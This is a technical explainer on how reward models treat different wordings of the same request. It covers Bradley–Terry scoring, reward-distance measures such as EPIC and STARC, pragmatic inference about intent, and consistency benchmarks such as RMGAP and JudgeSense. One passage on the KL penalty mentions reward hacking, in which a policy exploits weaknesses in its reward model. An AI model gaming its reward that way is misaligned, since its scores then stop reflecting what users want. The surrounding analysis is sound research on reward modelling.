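# How reward models represent different wordings of the same intended behavior

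## Where wording enters a reward model, and three ways to treat it

A reward model reads a request and a response and outputs a number, where a higher number means a better response. Developers of language models need these scores because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a clear explanation, although most people recognize one when they read it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose training one model to learn what a user intends from the user's feedback, and a second to earn high scores from the first through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Their plan depends on the explicit assumption that models can learn user intentions accurately enough from data.

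People mostly express their intentions in words, and they word the same intention in many ways. A slight rewording can leave what the person wants unchanged or change it a good deal.

Take a user who wants to know how vaccines work, in an explanation that a layperson can follow. The user might type any of these:

- "Explain it simply"
- "Use plain language"
- "Write for someone with no background in this"
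- "Explain it like I'm twelve"

Reply A explains in plain, adult language that a vaccine shows the immune system a harmless piece of a germ, so the body can act fast if the real one turns up. Reply B tells a childlike story about castle guards who study a wanted poster. Reply C is technical and starts with antigen presentation and memory B cells.

The *intent* is the behavior the user wants, and the *wording* is the words used to ask for it. Two wordings are *equivalent* if responses should rank in the same order under both. "Explain it simply", "Use plain language" and "Write for someone with no background in this" are nearly equivalent, with A ranked first and C last under all three. B may rank first under "Explain it like I'm twelve".

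### Learning a score from comparisons

Most reward models learn from choices. An annotator reads a request with two responses and marks the better one, and a developer collects many such pairs. To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that also serves to rate players from their wins and losses. It gives each item $i$ a strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to $i$'s share of their combined strength. Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can take any value, gives

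$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Suppose a reward model scores reply A at 2.0 and reply B at 0.5 under "Use plain language". The difference is 1.5, and $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts about an 82% chance that an annotator would choose A. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, which is 0.20 if the annotator picked A and 1.70 if the annotator picked B. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all the pairs.

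*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends treating the Bradley–Terry model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". The formula gives a convenient loss, but it has no term for differences in how annotators understood the request.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because annotators compare responses to the same request, the constant can differ from one request to the next. A reward model could give every reply three more points under "Explain it simply" than under "Use plain language" and still have the same loss. Ordinary training therefore teaches a model how to rank replies under each wording, but the loss doesn't tie the level of the scores under one wording to the level under another.

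*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares the textbook's title, describes how reward models are usually built. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small one that returns a single number. The network takes the request $x$ and the response $y$ as one text and condenses them into a vector $\phi(x,y)$, which has 4,096 numbers for the language model LLaMA 7B. The score is a weighted sum of those numbers. No separate part of the vector represents what the user wants. Wording, topic, style and quality all affect the same vector, and the weights can learn which of these effects should count only from the training pairs.

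### Selecting with the score and training on it

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. A language model writes $n$ responses to a request, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. If the candidates are A, B and C, the choice depends only on how their scores rank.

In reinforcement learning the score trains the *policy*, the model whose behavior the developer wants to improve. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective also charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, typically its own earlier version:

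$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that without this penalty, a policy may drift toward responses that exploit weaknesses in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a result by Yang and colleagues that best-of-n asymptotically optimizes the same kind of penalized objective.

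Adding a constant to all the scores for one request changes neither the winner of best-of-n nor the optimal policy for that request. It matters when someone compares scores between requests, for instance by throwing out every training example that scores below 1.

### The texts that carry human wording

Every reward model for a chatbot reads the user's request. A *scalar* reward model, the kind described so far, reads only the request and the response. Other kinds also read texts that specify what someone wants, and each of these specifications has its own wording.

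*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models that output only a number from *generative* ones, which write a verdict or critique from which the developer extracts the number. The most common generative reward model is a judge, a general language model with instructions on how to evaluate. One widely used judging instruction, reprinted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tells the judge to choose the answer that better follows the user's instructions and to consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. When a layperson asks about vaccines, "depth" and "level of detail" may lead the judge to prefer reply C, while the user's own words favor A. A developer who replaced "depth" with "clarity" might get a different winner for the same request.

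A *rubric-based* reward model breaks the evaluation into criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form, $r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$, where $c_k$ is a criterion in words, $s$ scores the response on that criterion and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. The wording enters through each $c_k$. Reply A probably passes the criterion "The reply avoids jargon", but it may fail "The reply uses only words that a twelve-year-old knows", which reply B passes. Liu, Xu and colleagues add that a rubric with a missing requirement can produce a misleading reward even when the critique based on it reads fluently.

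Guidelines for human annotators are unusual because the reward model never reads them. If one company tells its annotators to prefer the simplest answer, and another tells them to prefer the answer that suits a general adult reader, one group could choose A and the other B for the same request. A developer who pools their data would then have contradictory labels on identical inputs. The guidelines are *hidden context*, which is anything that affects the human judgment but is not among the model's inputs.

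Commands to robots and simulated agents have the longest history here. *Language-conditioned* reward models take an instruction as input and score how well a situation fulfills it. MacGlashan and colleagues had an early version in 2015, with symbolic reward functions designed largely by hand. Instruction-following research of 2018 and 2019 replaced these with neural networks that learn to score images of the situation. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues trained a network to estimate the probability that a state of a small grid world fulfills a command. The positive examples were commands paired with states that fulfilled them, and the negative examples came from the agent's own attempts. The agent earned a reward whenever the estimate exceeded one half. A formal grammar generated the 990 commands of the main task, such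 as one meaning "put a red circle north of a blue square". When the researchers held out a tenth of the commands during training, the agent did as well on those as on the rest.

Even these commands were ambiguous. For example, a block in the top-right corner might or might not count as "north of" one in the bottom-left. Bahdanau and colleagues chose, arbitrarily by their own account, to require immediate adjacency, and the reward model had to learn that meaning from the example states.

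*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) learned a reward from demonstrations in simulated houses, using commands of the form "go to X" and "move X to Y". An exact planner acting on the learned reward completed 52% of new tasks in familiar houses and 36% in unfamiliar ones. A policy that learned to copy optimal actions directly completed 20% and 8.5%. This is decent evidence for reading a command as a goal and leaving the route to a planner. It doesn't test paraphrase, because grammars like these give each goal a single wording, apart from mirror images ("a red circle north of a blue square", "a blue square south of a red circle"). Commands could still be ambiguous, since one house had two beds and the agent had no way to ask which one a command meant.

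Rewording a response can make it better or worse, particularly when the user has asked for simplicity, so its score may have good reason to change. Rewording a request without changing its intent does not change the correct ranking of responses. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark for reward models, separates these two kinds of rewording. Each task has four responses in distinct styles, a prompt that suits each response, and two paraphrases of every prompt. In an item on the meaning of "armed robbery", a request for a precise legal definition is matched with a terse, formal response, and a request about a safety workshop for teenagers is matched with a long, casual one. Switching between those requests tests *sensitivity* to a change in what the user wants, while switching between paraphrases of the same request tests whether the ranking holds when only the phrasing changes.

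### How alike the four wordings are

*Principles of plain language*, a US government writing guide, says that plain language doesn't mean dumbing a text down, and that writers should address eighth graders only when eighth graders are the readers. By that standard, reply B is the wrong answer to "Use plain language". But the guide also says that plain language depends on the audience, and one of its example audiences is PhD candidates. So "Use plain language" matches "Write for someone with no background in this" only because this user is a layperson.

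A request to "explain it simply" may also be a request for less text. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026), 16 people explored unfamiliar scientific topics using a slider that set the complexity of a chatbot's answers. When they moved toward simpler answers, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter text. But a reader with no background may need more text, since every assumed idea has to be spelled out. A could therefore be better than C under both wordings even if the ideal length of A differs between them, so the wordings should be called "near-equivalent" at most before testing.

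"Explain it like I'm twelve" is an *ambiguous wording*, one that fits two or more intents. Many adults use such phrases to mean "keep it simple", while a parent helping with homework may mean the age literally. The difference matters enough that *ELI-Why* (2025), a study of how well language models explain things, includes separate explanations for elementary, high-school and graduate readers.

Ordinary training handles this badly. Suppose that 60% of the people who type the phrase mean the idiom and would score A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, while 40% mean it literally and would reverse those scores. A then wins $0.6 \times 0.82 + 0.4 \times 0.18$, or about 56% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these choices learns a gap of about 0.26 between A and B. It would learn the same gap if everyone were nearly indifferent.

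### Remove, represent or infer

A person with intent $z$ chooses a wording $u$ and judges the response $y$ by how well it serves $z$. The reward model receives $u$ and $y$ but not $z$.

A developer can treat the wording as noise and train the model so that $r(u,y) = r(u',y)$ whenever $u$ and $u'$ express the same $z$. A reply then gets the same score whether the user types "simply" or "plain language". But training may also merge wordings with different intents, so that a real twelve-year-old could get the answer meant for adults.

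Another option is to represent the spread that $u$ leaves by having the model output a distribution, either over scores, $p(r \mid u, y)$, or over positions in the vector space where it represents text, $p(v \mid u)$. An ambiguous request should get a wider distribution. Distributions over scores extend ordinary practice, since *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of a reward model that uses them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* similarly treats each rubric as one draw from a distribution of possible rubrics. However, the width alone doesn't show what caused the spread, because careless annotators and two groups of users with opposite wishes can produce the same width.

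The remaining treatment is to infer $z$ from $u$, along with whatever else the conversation offers. The model estimates a probability for each intent and weights its scores accordingly:

$$r(u,y) = \sum_z p(z \mid u)\, R(z,y)$$

Here $R(z,y)$ measures how well response $y$ serves intent $z$. With the 60/40 split above, reply A scores 1.4 and reply B scores 1.1, so A ranks higher. If the user has mentioned a school project and the probability of the literal reading rises above one half, B ranks higher. The risk is that the model infers different intents from what are only different habits of speech. It could then treat users who write "plain language" differently from those who write "simply", even though both want the same thing.

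## When two wordings count as the same request

"Explain it simply" and "Use plain language" express the same intent, so a reward model should rank replies identically under both. "Explain it like I'm twelve" can express two different intents, so the model needs more than one possible ranking for it. These cases overlap, because some users mean "simply" when they say "like I'm twelve" and others don't. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DAIL*, attribute much of the difficulty of training agents on instructions to this flexibility of language.

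### Ambiguous requests and incomplete ones

Some requests lack necessary information rather than having a second meaning. "Explain it at my level" is clear enough, but nobody can act on it without knowing the user's level. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for removing information from AI agents' tasks, defines the two problems separately. A request has *semantic ambiguity* if it allows several valid interpretations, each leading to a different but possibly complete answer. It is *underspecified* if nobody can fulfill it without first getting critical information that it lacks.

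The distinction affects which response deserves the top score. For "Explain it like I'm twelve", the user wants either reply A (plain adult language) or reply B (the castle story), and a good guess may be enough. For "at my level", the best response may be a question. Pu and colleagues took tool-use tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve in at least one of three attempts and removed two pieces of information from each. The model then solved 38.7% of them. Letting it question a simulated user added 41.9 percentage points.

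Underspecification is hard to recognize just by reading, because a request with words missing can be a complete request for something else. If "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" loses its age range, what remains is a valid new task. Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents several times on each shortened task and classified it by the results. Of 233 shortened office tasks, the agents failed 146 every time, had varying outcomes on 54, and reliably guessed what was missing in 15. The other 18 had become new tasks. Vague wording could do more harm than a deletion, because agents that read "the file" often confidently picked the wrong one. These classes depend on the agents as well as the requests, so an agent that guesses better might succeed without information that these agents needed.

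### Comparing the texts

The cheapest test of equivalence looks only at the two texts. One version relies on *entailment*: a text entails another if a reader who accepts the first should also accept the second. Natural language inference (NLI) models estimate how probable this is. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) groups a language model's answers by meaning and counts two answers $s_i$ and $s_j$ to a question $x$ as equivalent if each entails the other with a probability above a threshold $t$:

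$$P_{\text{NLI}}(s_i \models s_j \mid x) > t \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{NLI}}(s_j \models s_i \mid x) > t$$

The other version turns each text into a vector, called an embedding, and accepts a pair if the vectors are similar enough. Zhou and Li filtered the paraphrases in RMGAP by embedding similarity.

Both versions do fairly well on ordinary answers, agreeing with human groupings on 79% to 89% of pairs in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025). Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested harder cases in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, using 1,000 pairs for each. When they changed only the key fact in a correct answer, a general sentence encoder still gave the contradictory pair a mean similarity of 0.91. NLI models made the opposite error, giving a mean score of 0.29 to pairs that express the same answer, such as "It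 is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris."

Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder to read each answer together with its question and to separate right answers from wrong ones. Using this encoder improved existing methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty in 120 of 126 settings. An encoder can therefore learn which differences matter, once someone has decided what should count as the same. The criterion for answers is the fact they state, but for requests it is the ranking of replies they call for, which a general encoder has never learned.

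Entailment also works poorly for requests. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, point out that questions are neither true nor false, so annotators must infer an implied assertion before judging entailment. Commands have the same problem. A developer could rewrite the requests as "The user wants a simple explanation" and "The user wants an explanation like one for a twelve-year-old". If the judge takes the second as an idiom, each statement entails the other and the pair passes the test. If the judge takes it literally, only the second entails the first. Jayaweera and Dorr give a similar example: "John likes Mary" seems to contradict "John doesn't know Mary", unless John is a fan who admires her from a distance. In an early entailment dataset, human judges agreed only 91% of the time, even after researchers removed problematic items. Ambiguity is one of several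 reasons for such disagreement.

The embedding version would probably also count "Explain simply how vaccines work" and "Explain how vaccines work like I'm twelve" as the same request, because they share their topic and most of their words.

Thresholds also cause a problem when a developer sorts many wordings into groups. True equivalence is transitive, but *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) acknowledges that its mutual-entailment test is slightly "soft" and sometimes accepts pairs that aren't quite equivalent. "Explain it simply" might match "Keep it short and simple", which might match "Keep it short". A method that puts all linked texts into one group would then treat "Explain it simply" and "Keep it short" as the same request, although a short technical reply satisfies only the second.

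### Comparing the rankings

A behavioral test applies the definition of equivalence directly. It takes a set of replies, ranks them under each wording and compares the orders. For the vaccine question, the intended ranks are as follows, with C as the technical reply:

| Wording | A: plain, adult | B: castle story | C: technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Explain it simply" | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| "Use plain language" | 1 | 2 | 3 |
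| "Write for someone with no background in this" | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| "Explain it like I'm twelve", as an idiom | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| "Explain it like I'm twelve", meant literally | 2 | 1 | 3 |

"Explain it like I'm twelve" and "Explain it simply" can pass a textual test for being the same request but fail the behavioral one, because the ranking of responses A and B reverses for everyone who means "like I'm twelve" literally.

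Comparing only the majority choice could miss this failure. With the earlier 60/40 split of users, people choose A over B in about 56% of comparisons under "like I'm twelve" and 82% under "simply". A wins under both wordings, so the test should also compare how often people choose each reply. About 50 comparisons per wording would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

The result also depends on which replies are in the set. Suppose reply D is a two-sentence version of A. Someone who types "Explain it simply" might prefer D for its brevity, while a reader with no background may need everything in A. Two wordings that matched on three replies would then differ once D is added. Zhou and Li's consistency measure requires a reward model to rank four replies identically under three wordings. A random ranker would do this about once in 576 tries, but four replies are still a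 tiny sample of what a policy could write.

If a reward model produces different rankings for two wordings, the model may be at fault or the wordings may not be equivalent. The rankings alone can't settle both questions. A developer who already knows that the wordings are equivalent can conclude that the model is at fault, while one who trusts the model has reason to think that the wordings differ.

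### Comparing the rewards

Another approach treats the scores under each wording as a reward function of their own, and checks whether the two functions favor the same behavior. For single replies, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, defines two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the request:

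$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$$

Adding a constant to all the scores under one wording changes neither the ranking nor the optimal policy.

In tasks with several steps, rewards can differ in more complicated ways and still favor the same behavior. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *potential-based shaping*. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$, and changes the reward for taking action $a$ and moving from $s$ to $s'$:

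$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much a reward loses value with each step of delay.

Take an agent that can either outline its explanation first or write it at once. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, with a potential of 2 at the start, 6 after the outline and 0 at the end:

| Step | Original reward | Change from shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
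| Start to outline | 0 | 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Outline to finished reply | 10 | 0 − 6 = −6 | 4 |
| Start to finished reply | 5 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |

Before shaping, outlining first earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and writing at once earns 5. After shaping, they earn 3.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7 and 3. Every reward is different, but both totals have dropped by 2, the potential at the start, so outlining still leads by 4. If a reward model gave the original rewards under "Explain it simply" and the new ones under "Use plain language", comparing individual scores would make the two wordings look like different requests, even though an agent would learn the same behavior from both.

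Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. For example, a flat bonus for every outline might teach an agent to write outlines forever.

Two reward functions can share a best policy and still rank other policies differently. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A is out of reach, it goes to C, the user's last choice. The same thing can happen in best-of-n sampling. Two reward models that both rank reply A first will pick the same reply whenever A is among the candidates, but may pick different ones when it isn't.

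Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by shaping, by multiplication by a positive number, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected value. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) builds on this theorem to measure how far apart two reward functions are. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, such measures are pseudometrics, which means that the distance between two different functions can be zero, as it should be when the functions are equivalent.

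The earlier measure by Gleave and colleagues, called EPIC, first removes any shaping and then computes

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of rewards. With one request and no later steps, only the correlation matters. Suppose replies A, B and C score 2, 0.5 and −1 under "Explain it simply" and 7, 4 and 1 under "Use plain language". The second set is twice the first plus three, so the distance is 0. If "like I'm twelve" is literal and the scores are 0.5, 2 and −1, the correlation is 0.5 and so is the distance. Weighting the two readings 60/40, as before, gives 1.4, 1.1 and −1. The replies rank as they do under "simply", but the distance is 0.20, so the measure registers a difference that the ranking misses.

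A distance of zero doesn't guarantee identical training, however. Under the penalized objective, *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the optimal policy as

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

With $\tau = 1$ and a reference model equally likely to write each of the three replies, the trained policy writes A 79% of the time under the "simply" scores and 95% under the "plain language" scores. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty.

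Reward distances are useful because they limit *regret*, the reward lost by following a policy that suits the wrong reward function. Gleave and colleagues proved that regret is at most a constant times the EPIC distance, and that the constant is larger if the data cover the agent's behavior poorly. Skalse and colleagues object that this form of regret usually isn't the one that matters in practice. Their STARC distances give both upper and lower limits on worst-case regret, and are zero exactly when two rewards order all policies alike. However, STARC distances depend on the environment. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance could give a lower limit in every environment, since no policy does worse than another where actions have no effect. Across 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

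Estimating these distances is harder than defining them. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped version of itself. The true distance was 0, but sampling noise raised the estimate to about 0.9, compared with about 1.7 for the exactly opposite reward. Estimates this noisy can rank pairs by closeness, but they can't show that two wordings are equivalent.

A more basic limit is that the reward test measures only how a model treats two wordings, so establishing what people mean by them requires other evidence. A reward model whose scores never depend on the wording passes the test for every pair, including "Explain it simply" and "Write for immunologists".

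### What a choice of words reveals

The tests so far treat a wording as a label for an intent. According to pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, speakers choose their words for reasons. Someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" probably did not eat them all, because if they had, "all" would have been more informative.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, build on a formal version of this idea, the Rational Speech Acts framework. A speaker with intent $z$ tends to choose the wording $u$ with the highest usefulness $U(u,z)$, and a *pragmatic listener* reasons backward from the choice:

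$$P(u \mid z) \propto e^{\beta U(u,z)}, \qquad P(z \mid u) \propto P(u \mid z)\,P(z)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the speaker picks the most useful wording. Suppose 90% of users want an explanation for an adult and 10% want one for a child. If 10% of the first group and 60% of the second would type "like I'm twelve", then users who type the phrase make up 9% of all users from the first group and 6% from the second. Seeing the phrase raises the probability of the literal intent, an explanation for a child, from 10% to 40%.

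Sumers and colleagues tested their model with a game in which people advised tourists on picking mushrooms. An *instruction* named a mushroom to take, and a *description* gave the value of a feature, such as blue being worth −2. Each tourist would visit one patch that the adviser could see, and then zero, one or three unknown patches. The model assumes that speakers weigh the present patch against the future ones:

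$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}$$

where $H$ is the total number of patches. Instructions should be best for a single patch, and descriptions should become more useful as $H$ grows.

The 99 participants chose 2,772 messages, mostly as the model predicts. They favored instructions for one patch and descriptions for more than one, and all but three participants used both. The researchers then gave the messages to simulated listeners. A literal listener earned an average reward of 0.79 on future patches, while a pragmatic listener that inferred both the number of patches and the speaker's values earned 0.94.

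"Take the spotted red one" and "spotted is good" can lead a listener to pick the same mushroom in the visible patch, so a behavioral test on that patch alone would count them as the same advice. But they may lead to different choices in the next patch. The experiment is good evidence that the kind of message reveals what the speaker has in mind. It is much weaker evidence about near-synonyms like "simply" and "plain language", because participants chose among messages that differed in content.

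Speakers also choose words out of habit. A user may have copied "like I'm twelve" from a friend or saved it in a template years ago. If people in both groups typed the phrase equally often, seeing it would leave the chance of literal intent at 10%, and a listener that still assumed 40% would be overinterpreting. The correct inference depends on how much more often one group uses the phrase, which can differ between communities and individuals.

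Even in the mushroom game, participants regularly preferred the accurate message, although the theory predicts that a speaker will exaggerate a feature's value if that helps the tourist. The listener that had to infer the number of patches also slightly outperformed one that was given it, 0.94 to 0.93. Sumers and colleagues take this as a sign that participants didn't follow the model exactly. They cite earlier work by Milli and Dragan suggesting that it is safest to assume a person is not deliberately teaching. On that advice, a reward model should attach different intents to near-synonyms only when there is evidence from actual choices.

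### Who checks the paraphrases

Developers need thousands of paraphrases, so they usually have language models write and check them. The test can be circular if the same model is later the reward model being tested. For example, a model that treats "like I'm twelve" as only an idiom will approve it as a paraphrase of "simply". It will then rank replies identically under both wordings and get a perfect consistency score because of its mistake, while a model that accounts for the literal meaning could score lower.

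RMGAP is partly open to this problem. Language models wrote its paraphrases, and DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the reward models Zhou and Li tested, was also one of the two models that reviewed the quality of the responses and prompts. A separate embedding filter, the second reviewer and a third model that settled disagreements reduce the dependence on DeepSeek, but these checks all rely on text. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) call the equivalence of their judging instructions a "construct assumption" because their automated audit checks structure, not meaning.

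Zhou and Li also inspected a random 20% of their items by hand, or about 219 of 1,097. If a check of that size found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1.4%. That figure would cover only the errors that inspectors can see, though, because reading two wordings side by side is still a textual test.

Human checks are more informative when the judges don't know they are checking a paraphrase. A developer could show each wording to a different group, have both groups rank the same replies, and compare the rankings. Better still, the developer could ask the people who typed the requests which reply they would keep. An inspector might well approve "Explain it like I'm twelve" as a paraphrase of "Explain it simply", but a parent who typed the first to help with homework would keep the reply that tells a story about a castle.

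## How much scores change when only the wording changes

Current reward models often change their rankings when only the wording of a request changes. Zhou and Li tested 24 models on RMGAP, where each model ranked the same four responses under three paraphrases of a prompt. No model gave the same ranking under all three more than about 60% of the time. But some judges also change their verdicts when the wording stays the same, so a good measurement has to separate the effect of wording from this noise.

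### Paraphrased requests

To build RMGAP, Zhou and Li started with 3,371 requests from existing test sets for chat, writing, reasoning and safety. A language model from a pool of seven wrote four responses to each request. Their styles vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, each with five levels, and any two of the four styles differ by at least eight levels in total. A model then read all four responses together and wrote matching prompts, each describing a situation in which one response would be the best choice. After quality checks, 1,097 items remained, each with 12 prompts, including paraphrases. Solutions to math and coding problems had to be correct, so that only style could make one better than another.

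The benchmark has three measures. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of comparisons in which the response that suits the prompt scores higher than one that doesn't. *Best-of-n accuracy* is the share of prompts for which the suitable response scores highest of all four. Random scores would give 50% and 25%. *Ranking consistency* ignores which response is right and compares only the rankings $\pi_i(p_1)$, $\pi_i(p_2)$ and $\pi_i(p_3)$ that a model produces under the three wordings in group $i$:

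$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\pi_i(p_1)=\pi_i(p_2)=\pi_i(p_3)\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if all three rankings are identical and 0 otherwise, and $M$ is the number of groups.

The results depend heavily on how a model produces its scores. A *listwise* judge reads all four responses and writes out a ranking. A *pointwise* judge rates each response separately on a scale of 1 to 10. A *verifier* judges whether a response is good, and its score comes from the probability it gives to "YES".

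| Model | Type | Consistency | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-n accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 57.95% | 69.97% | 49.16% |
| Qwen3-235B | listwise | 16.34% | 69.77% | 49.27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | listwise | 10.08% | 67.83% | 46.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | listwise | 1.64% | 58.23% | 36.84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | verifier | 34.58% | 66.81% | 43.82% |
| Qwen3-235B | pointwise | 40.01% | 58.08% | 34.61% |
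| DeepSeek-V3.2 | pointwise | 42.26% | 52.51% | 29.15% |

The first two rows show the best pairwise and best-of-n accuracy of all 24 models. The small scalar model and the much larger listwise judge are almost equally accurate, but the scalar model is more than three times as consistent.

The consistency test is strict because a model passes only if it gives the same ranking under all three wordings. If a model gives its usual ranking with probability $q$ under each wording, independently, it passes about $q^3$ of the time. The scalar model's consistency of 57.95% then corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.83, and the listwise judge's 16.34% to about 0.55. On this assumption, the scalar model departs from its usual ranking under roughly one wording in six, and the listwise judge under almost half.

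Wording probably isn't the only reason for the listwise judges' low consistency. Zhou and Li shuffled the four responses before each listwise ranking, so a judge could see a different order with each paraphrase, and language models often favor a response because of its position. They report no test in which a judge ranked the same responses twice with the same prompt. A scalar model scores each response separately and gives the same text practically the same score every time, so changes in its scores come from the wording.

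These paraphrases also differ from most rewordings by real users. The prompts average about 130 to 220 tokens, depending on the domain, and many describe a whole scenario, such as a safety workshop for teenagers, which the paraphrases keep. Someone who types "Explain it simply" instead of "Use plain language" gives the model far less context.

### Why a model can be accurate but inconsistent

A reward model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent, but its best-of-n accuracy would be only 25%, because the response it scored highest would be the right one for just one of the four prompts. A model that always ranked the right response first and the other three in random order would have a best-of-n accuracy of 100% but a consistency of about 3%.

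DeepSeek-V3.2 shows a milder version of this contrast. It is much more accurate but much less consistent as a listwise judge than as a pointwise one. Comparing the responses side by side probably makes it better at identifying which one fits the prompt, but also makes its ranking more sensitive to small changes. Ties may add to the contrast. A pointwise judge has only ten possible ratings, so it will often give two responses the same one, which counts as an error in pairwise accuracy but doesn't necessarily disturb the ranking.

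The consistency figure alone is therefore a limited guide for a developer who uses best-of-n sampling. It counts a swap between the third- and fourth-ranked responses as a failure, although the user gets a different response only when the top-ranked one changes, as in a swap between the first and second.

### Correcting for a judge's own noise

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run unchanged. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was zero both times. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Someone who had changed a word in the instructions between the two runs might have wrongly attributed these differences to the new wording.

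JudgeSense, the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, corrects for this. It has 880 items from datasets with human labels, and tests 25 judges on four tasks: whether a statement is factually correct, how coherent a summary is on a scale from 1 to 5, which of two passages is more relevant to a query, and which of two responses is better. Each item comes with two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both followed by a request for YES or NO. The judge answers under each instruction twice. The measure is the difference between two rates of agreement:

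$$\Delta = J_{\text{para}} - J_{\text{rep}}$$

Here $J_{\text{para}}$ is how often the judge gives the same answer under both instructions, and $J_{\text{rep}}$ is how often it gives the same answer when given the same instruction twice.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of 250 summaries, it gave 198 of them the same rating under both wordings of the instruction, so $J_{\text{para}}$ was 0.792. When the instruction was repeated unchanged, it gave the same rating 99.8% of the time. The difference is −0.206, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.258 to −0.154, so nearly all of this judge's disagreement came from the rewording.

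On the same task, one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash changed more than a third of its ratings whether or not the instruction changed. Its two rates of agreement were 0.628 and 0.630, so the small difference between them (−0.002) does not mean its ratings were stable.

The mathematics explains why noise can hide an effect of wording. For a given item, let $p_k$ be the probability that the judge gives answer $k$ under the first instruction, and $q_k$ the probability under the second. Two independent answers agree across the instructions with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. They agree within one instruction with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$ or $\sum_k q_k^2$. Subtracting the average of the last two from the first gives

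$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(p_k^2 + q_k^2\right) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

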